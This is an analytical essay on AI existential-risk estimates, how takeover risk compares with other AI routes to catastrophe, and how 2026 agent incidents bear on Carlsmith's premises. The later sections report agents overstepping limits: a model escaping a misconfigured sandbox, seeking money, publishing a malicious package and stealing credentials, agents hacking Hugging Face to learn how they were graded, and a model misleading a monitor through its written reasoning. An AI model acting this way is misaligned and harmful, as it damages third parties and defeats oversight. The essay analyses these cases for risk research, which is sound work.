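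Bensinger's medians are well above the 5% that Carlsmith published in the same year. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* warned against giving the difference much weight, because Carlsmith's figure covers only one type of scenario, and only until 2070. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar group in 2021 and divided the risk among scenarios, a breakdown that Bensinger's two questions don't allow.

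A more recent survey of specialists is even less useful for isolating the effect of agency on risk estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. That median is five times the one AI Impacts found for a similar outcome within 100 years, but everybody at the summit had chosen to work on such risks.

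The summit's question didn't name a cause, so the 25% includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. One respondent put most of their probability of extinction on the after-effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some wouldn't count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped what happened. A separate question about timing defined AGI by the share of jobs it could do, so the answers can't be used to tell who expected agents either. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel similarly described its scenarios mainly by what AI could do.

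The summit survey separated the dangers only indirectly, through a question about resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort spent on preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On takeover by misaligned AI, the group leaned very slightly towards less effort, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. Many of these specialists evidently take seriously a danger that doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. But they were judging where extra effort would do the most good, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greater threat and still think human takeover gets too little attention.

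## How much risk remains when weakly agentic systems are counted separately?

To show how much risk would remain if misaligned agents never took over, a forecaster has to give both the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI and the probability of any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The difference is a first estimate of the remaining risk. Few forecasters have published both figures, and the differences range from about 5 percentage points to 24, largely because forecasters include different things in the broader figure.

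### Forecasters who gave two figures

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 35–40%. So 5 to 10 points, or between a seventh and a quarter of his total, come from scenarios the premises don't cover.

Some of that gap probably comes from agentic systems, because Carlsmith's premises also leave out some takeovers by APS systems, such as an escape from a laboratory. If Lifland gave these any weight, the risk that doesn't depend on agents is smaller than the gap.

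Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped start, published a more complicated set of figures in 2022. Eleven members took part, and the group also calculated separate results for the five who, before joining, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
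| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe that AI might cause. It is tempting to divide 25 by 38, and one early summary of the forecasts did so, concluding that takeover made up about two-thirds of the risk. But the 25% allows for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives this century, while the 38% takes the arrival of AGI for granted. The usual correction removes that possibility first:

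25% ÷ 81% = 31%

31% ÷ 38% = 82%

On this reckoning takeover is about four-fifths of the risk, and other routes supply about 7 of the 38 points.

Even the corrected version compares figures with different dates and conditions. The 31% is the chance of a takeover by 2100 if transformative AI arrives by then, even if it arrives as late as 2095. The 38% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and has no deadline for the catastrophe. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare and more time for something to go wrong, so the takeover risk under the conditions for the 38% is probably above 31%, and takeover's share of the 38% is probably above 82%.

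"Transformative AI" and "AGI" aren't quite the same. Dividing the 25% by the 73% for AGI gives 34%, which would raise takeover's share to 90%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, so dividing one of the group's figures by another won't necessarily give a third.

The same calculation for the five gives a takeover risk of 16%, which is 71% of their total risk and again leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else. So the five saw roughly half as much danger of takeover as the whole group, but about the same danger from other causes. Five people are too few to establish much, but a similar pattern appeared in the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters, who disagreed far more about AI intentionally causing extinction than about people misusing it.

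Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to create the training technique behind ChatGPT, sees much more risk outside takeover. In 2023 he published these estimates:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by AI systems that earlier AI systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
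| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total: humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points. The last 15 cover outcomes such as people driving themselves crazy, setting up a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology changes very fast.

Christiano's remainder of 24 points is large partly because it covers so much. It includes the possibility that AI speeds up change until some other technology kills people, though he wouldn't describe such deaths as "from AI". He also warns that his figures have about half a significant figure of precision and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so 22 out of 46 is best read as "about half".

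The 24 points also aren't an estimate of the risk if nobody built agents, and they are poor evidence about it. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a world with such AI would very probably contain agents. A war in that world could kill most people even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted, so Christiano's figures are still good evidence that AI could end badly without a takeover.

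Readers sometimes mistake estimates of overall AI risk for estimates of the risk of AI takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces part of a Wikipedia list, describes the figures as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, and shows Christiano at 50%. That is close to his 46% for a ruined future, but more than twice his 22% for takeover of any kind. He gave only 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover within ten years. The same list shows Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, with a note that this includes "intentional misuse", so it isn't an estimate of losing control alone.

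### How researchers divided the risk among scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to say what had probably happened. Of these, 75 replied. Each respondent divided the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Does it need agents? |
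|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they later turn on people | Yes |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | Disputed |
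| War | Humans fight a war that would not have happened, or not as badly, without AI | No |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | No, though an agent might help |
| Other | Anything else | Unknown |

The first part of Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" is hard to classify. In one example, people want safe streets but can only measure reported crime, so they train AI to reduce reported crime. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article about the survey, describes a police robot that makes crimes as hard as possible to report, then deceives everyone involved so that they don't close the loophole. Such a robot is planning against its overseers, and if it also understands what they could do to stop it, it has most of what Carlsmith means by an APS system.

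But much simpler software could produce the same decline. A program could try out small changes to police procedures and keep whichever ones lower the number of reports. It wouldn't need a model of the police chief, or of anything except that number. If programs like this ran most of society, people could lose their influence over the future even though nothing was trying to take it.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". When each person's answers for the three scenarios about misaligned AI were added together, the median total was 50%.

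The share of that total attributable to agents depends partly on whether the disputed scenario, easily measured goals, is counted. The mean answers were 16% for superintelligence, 16% for influence-seeking systems, 18% for easily measured goals and 25% for "other". The two scenarios that clearly need agents add up to 32%. Adding the disputed one gives 50%, and adding everything under "other" gives 75%. The true share could be almost anywhere in that range, since at least a few people who chose "other" described variations on the takeover scenarios.

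Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The averages are evenly spread mostly because respondents favoured different scenarios, not because the typical researcher thought them all equally likely. The median respondent rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

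The definition of an AI catastrophe is a further problem. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers disasters that AI causes directly and those in which it is an important contributing factor. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it permanently falls far short of its potential.

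One reader pointed out that the definition counts a nuclear war that destroys civilisation in 2050 as an existential catastrophe due to AI, even if nobody has built AGI by then, as long as an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so more clearly, and they doubted that many respondents had thought of them. Another reader complained that the question combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little.

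Any respondent who used the full definition would have assigned less of the total to misaligned agents. The survey is therefore more likely to overstate the residual share than understate it, at least if "residual" means harm that AI systems help to cause. The answers are also six years old.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that these respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. If agents account for 32% to 75% of that, the remaining risk is 2.5 to 6.8 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by means, but it suggests that even people who had made AI safety their career thought a good part of the danger might not come from misaligned agents. In later interviews with experts, *Big Picture AI Safety* likewise found that takeover was the most common disaster scenario, while some people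 stressed instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions.

### Would people notice and correct the damage?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith worries less about AI systems that don't seek power, because people could notice the harm and step in, and because such a system can do harm only with the power it already has. He accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison than a nuclear meltdown, since they spread by themselves, but they still can't plan around the people fighting them.

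There is some support for this optimism. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that computer viruses have long been able to spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. One commenter on Christiano's estimates gave similar figures for many of the outcomes but doubted that humanity would ruin its future without a takeover, because they thought the world was "really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort.

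Carlsmith sets aside misuse, which leaves an obvious gap in the argument. A tool that designs pathogens won't resist being switched off, but the terrorist who owns it will hide it, copy it and try again after a failure. The person supplies the planning and hostility that the software lacks. The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control, through malicious use or because too much depends on a single point of failure.

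The argument also assumes that people will still be able to notice and correct problems. Kasirzadeh (2024) questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-related disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

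Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new jobs have replaced them. Governments watch everyone, and criminals attack infrastructure through hacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust any source enough to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

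Almost every failure in Kasirzadeh's story would be survivable by itself. Carlsmith's example of a faulty electrical grid is reassuring because engineers can fix the grid, but in Kasirzadeh's story the engineers have lost their communications, the government has lost the public's trust, and many other problems need fixing at the same time.

She responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, pointing out that the modern world is much more interconnected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is good evidence that disruption spreads fast. But economies and supply chains recovered, so it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, as it must be in an existential catastrophe.

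Kasirzadeh gives no probability to put into the formula. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, and she leaves quantifying it to later work. Her argument does give a reason to distrust a very low estimate of the remaining risk that rests entirely on society's ability to correct its mistakes. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh's work to argue that the two-premise model of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to be more complicated because it leaves out accumulative routes.

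Many experts worry about risks that could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 272 experts who rated the severity of AI risks also chose the three, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). But the experts were judging harm over five years, and someone can be very worried about disinformation without expecting it to contribute to the end of civilisation.

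Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people, for example as workers, voters and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less, and people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

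Gradual disempowerment may not belong in the residual. It doesn't require misaligned power-seeking, but replacing most human workers might well require systems that plan, for the same reasons Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build them. If so, a world without agents would also be safer from gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes AI agents that run homes and factories, and networks of hacked devices with "agentic abilities", although the collapse doesn't depend on any of them seeking power over humanity. Both risk estimates should therefore be somewhat lower for a reader who expects only tools, but not for one who expects well-behaved agents.

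Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts are unlikely to unfold as written because they treat society as almost passive, and any reaction it does have makes matters worse. For example, Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Real people form movements, change laws and refuse to use products they dislike, any of which might slow or reverse the decline.

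This is a strong objection to scenarios of steady decline into catastrophe, and it fits Carlsmith's view that people would step in, but it doesn't clearly lower the risk. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. And people may notice a problem without fixing it. Greenhouse gas emissions have been very hard to reduce because many people benefit from the activities that produce them. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI may be just as difficult to stop, even if the AI never resists.

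### Adding the risks together

Suppose somebody puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned agents at 5% and the risk from all other routes at 3%. Adding them gives 8%, but that counts twice any future in which both would happen. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%

The two risks probably aren't independent, because a careless world would be more exposed to both. For example, the world might be equally likely to turn out careless, with risks of 9% and 5.5%, or careful, with risks of 1% and 0.5%. The averages would still be 5% and 3%. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 14% in the careless world and 1.5% in the careful one, which averages 7.75%. This is slightly lower than the 7.85% for independent risks, because the two disasters would overlap more often.

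The correction hardly matters when the risks are this small, because the total must be between 5% and 8% however the risks are related. It matters a great deal for larger risks, such as 30% and 20%, which combine to 44% if they are independent but could total anything from 30% to 50% if they are not.

Whether these estimates can be added depends on what each one already includes. Christiano's 22%, 9% and 15% are separate categories of a single outcome, so they add up to 46%. The formula for independent risks would give too low a total. Carlsmith's 5% can't be added to the 2% that experts gave for a world of slow AI progress, because the 5% is for an existential catastrophe by 2070 and the 2% is for a death toll by 2100.

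The gap between a wide figure and a takeover figure also understates how dangerous the other routes would be by themselves. When Lifland gives takeover 30%, the other routes can add to his total only in the remaining 70% of futures. If something made takeover impossible and changed nothing else, those routes would threaten all of them. For independent risks, the danger that would remain is

(wider figure − takeover figure) ÷ (1 − takeover figure)

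The table applies this to the paired estimates, using the corrected takeover figures for Samotsvety. The last two columns are calculated here and have all the problems of the figures they are based on.

| Source | Takeover | Any AI catastrophe | Gap | Risk if takeover were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | 5–10 points | 7–14% |
| Samotsvety, all eleven | 31% | 38% | 7 points | 10% |
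| Samotsvety, the five | 16% | 23% | 7 points | 8% |
| Christiano | 22% | 46% | 24 points | 31% |

If the risks share causes, the figures in the last column are probably too low. Preventing takeovers would mostly make a difference in worlds where people are careless, which are also the worlds where a war or an engineered pandemic is most likely.

These forecasters also imagined futures in which people build very capable AI, much of it agentic, so even the last column doesn't give the probability of catastrophe in a world where the agency premise is false.

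## What happens to the estimates now that AI agents are in use?

Every estimate so far relies on a forecast about whether advanced AI systems will be agents. Since 2025, AI companies have sold agents that can do hours of programming without help, so researchers can now check part of that forecast against real systems.

### Do the systems of late 2026 meet the APS definition?

Hacking is one of the tasks that can satisfy Carlsmith's capability test, if a system beats the best humans at it and can automate it almost completely. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that Anthropic's Mythos model had "nation-state-level hacking ability" by March 2026. That makes it as good as the best human teams but not clearly better, though a company can run many copies of a model at once. In mathematics, AI systems have progressed from solving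 Olympiad problems to proving theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

AI agents are weaker at running research projects. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, tried a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and saw a substantial improvement over another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought full automation of AI research unlikely. The APS definition requires ability at only some powerful tasks, so a system that is good enough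 at hacking can meet it without being able to run research projects.

Planning is the easiest property to confirm. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, which presumably lies between those tasks and reliable work over several weeks. The best illustration of its planning comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026 about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. The models were taking hacking tests in which they had to find a secret on a target machine. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

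In one incident, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, a phone number to get the address, and money to get the number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

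This is clearly agentic planning. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because Mythos 5's task was to find a secret and it went looking for money. Its ten hours gave it enough time to steal, which the agent in Carlsmith's ten-minute coding example did not have.

Strategic awareness is the least settled property. A language model can easily give a sensible description of what would happen if somebody switched it off, but the definition also requires it to use that knowledge when it plans. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of them got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Yudkowsky,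 Soares and Sabien add that OpenAI's agents acquired resources and tried to "systematically investigate their own mortality".

Kapoor and Narayanan are looking for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so it is useful that both pairs describe agents escaping restrictions. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how it will be graded is using some model of its overseers to plan, but this doesn't show that it understands what gaining lasting power over them would involve.

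The evidence from Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that the internet was real. If it meant this, it badly misunderstood its own situation, which counts against strategic awareness. Anthropic came to doubt that it meant it. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Yet Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested, which makes strategic awareness especially hard to measure.

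The best systems of late 2026 are APS systems if the definition is read loosely. They may fall slightly short of a strict reading, which requires a reliable understanding of power and nearly complete automation of a powerful task.

### What is left of the 20%?

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives mostly reflected the possibility that modular and specialised systems would do nearly all the work. The AI industry of 2026 doesn't fit that description. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and METR's June 2026 progress report describes those agents as doing significant engineering work. Specialised systems are still common, but Carlsmith expected them to be, whether or not his premise was true.

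Modularity has also taken a different form from Drexler's collection of bounded services. The Hugging Face incident involved a collection whose parts were already agents.

Some doubt remains, because developers might learn to sell planners that ignore questions of power if strategic awareness adds little to an agent's usefulness. Safety concerns could also hold agents back. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down a form of training to improve safety. But a company that slows down because its product is dangerous may still have a strong incentive to build it. A reader persuaded by all this might give 95% each to premise 1, that APS systems are feasible, and premise 2, that people have strong incentives to build them.

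### How far can this move the total?

Combining those two numbers with Carlsmith's original figures for the later premises raises his estimate from 5.1% to 8.9%. Even certainty about both premises would not quite double it. Anyone who started from his numbers and has since moved to 20% or 50% must also have changed their mind about how soon the danger will come, how hard alignment is, or how well people will respond to failures.

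The date when APS systems arrive also affects the later premises. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". If APS systems already exist, developers have had about five of those years. Something could also go wrong during the 44 years left before his 2070 deadline, whereas Carlsmith originally had to allow for systems that might not appear until the 2060s. But people will have longer to learn from weaker agents. The net effect is probably to raise the total probability, though by how much is a matter of judgement.

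The agents' behaviour is evidence as well. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if alignment is hard ÷ probability if it is not)

Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the agents' record is 1.5 times as likely in a world where alignment is hard, the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. If it is 1.5 times as likely in a world where alignment is manageable, the probability falls to 31%. The factor of 1.5 is invented. The table applies updates of this size to premise 3 (alignment difficulty) and premise 5 (permanent disempowerment), treats premises 1 and 2 as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the other two.

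| What the agents' record suggests | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 40% | 40% | 9.9% |
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 40% | 12.4% |
| Alignment is hard and people respond badly | 50% | 50% | 15.4% |
| Alignment is manageable | 31% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Alignment is manageable and people respond well | 31% | 31% | 5.8% |

The estimate is above 5.1% even in the most reassuring row, because mildly reassuring evidence about the agents lowers it by less than the certainty that they exist raises it. Returning to 5.1% by changing only premise 3 would require lowering that premise's probability to 21%. The record would justify that only if it were about 2.5 times as likely if alignment is manageable as if it is hard.

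### What the incidents suggest about alignment

Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before release, but Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks didn't reveal misalignment as serious as it found in these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation.

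Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 is uncomfortably close to premise 3, which is about misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. The company trained one version on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle, and another without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake.

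The same episode gives some reason for optimism, because the missing training seems to work. Anthropic measured how far its models twist evidence to justify what they are doing, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of the alignment tasks averaged about 2.8.

Newer models also behaved better when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, and the rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were only 21% and 22%, so these figures don't show steady progress. They may also be too high for all the models, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved correctly described their surroundings as at least partly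 fake.

In the four real incidents, Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals beyond its task or was working with other agents. This is some evidence against the most frightening kind of misalignment, in which a system constantly pursues a hidden aim. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

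In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Subramani (2026) gives about a 90% chance that current systems strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, Subramani gives an 80% chance that this will stay true through to early superintelligence, or 72% overall. Even then, Subramani thinks the risk from misalignment would be above 10%, because the systems would still behave badly on a tiny minority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in a reply. He thought most of the risk came from systems that consistently have bad goals, and that rare lapses mattered mainly because they made such systems more likely.

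Anthropic's figures support Subramani's point about rare inputs. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found only six runs in which a model broke into a real system, but Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs once the researchers recreated the right conditions. For Carlsmith's fourth premise to hold, only some deployed systems need to meet situations in which they seek power, so a low average rate of bad behaviour does little to rule it out. However, the premise also requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and these incidents caused far less.

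### How well did people respond?

Carlsmith hoped that early failures would lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to build less nuclear power. The response in 2026 was fairly quick. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. It also installed monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. METR's president testified at a September hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

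There were also signs of how correction could fail. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic made a similar mistake at first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic regretted using what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

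People may also have less time to learn from alignment failures, which Carlsmith warned could happen if AI research were automated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

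### Low risk because of limited capability

Some experts accept that current systems are agents and still judge the immediate risk to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing.

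This argument doesn't depend on AI systems being tools, and neither do the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which concern topics like hidden abilities, misalignment and safeguards. Limited capability is a reason to doubt Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 for now, because the agents may be too weak to do great damage or to keep power if people fight back. It isn't a reason to doubt that people will build and deploy agents.

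The weakness of today's agents will become less reassuring as models improve. In its June tests, METR was already unable to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Somebody who puts the risk from today's agents near zero because they are weak could therefore still accept Carlsmith's estimate of 9.9%, or a higher one, for the period up to 2070.

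### Who has changed their estimate?

People who have recently changed their minds often express greater urgency rather than give a new probability. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing development soon, and links to statements by Kokotajlo, Christiano and Amodei, who had all given high estimates before. We can't tell from a call to slow down how far those estimates have moved, if at all, since someone whose estimate for takeover has stayed at 22% may want a slowdown because the date now looks closer.

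Cotra attributes the change to the incidents, which bear mostly on alignment, and to an apparent acceleration in AI progress, which affects timelines. Neither reason is that AI turned out to be agentic, although the incidents could hardly have happened if it had not.

Anthropic's wording has become slightly less reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises Anthropic's earlier position that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A year later, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "low". The two reports cover different models and define the danger differently, so the change in wording doesn't measure an increase in risk. But Anthropic says the 2026 incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures can be.

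Carlsmith's report still gives the figure of more than 10% that he added in 2022. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he focuses on how to solve the alignment problem technically. Forecasters who want to update the premises about alignment and its failure have few ways to measure them. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for testing whether increasingly powerful systems would try to take control, and that good scores on companies' alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to pass them.
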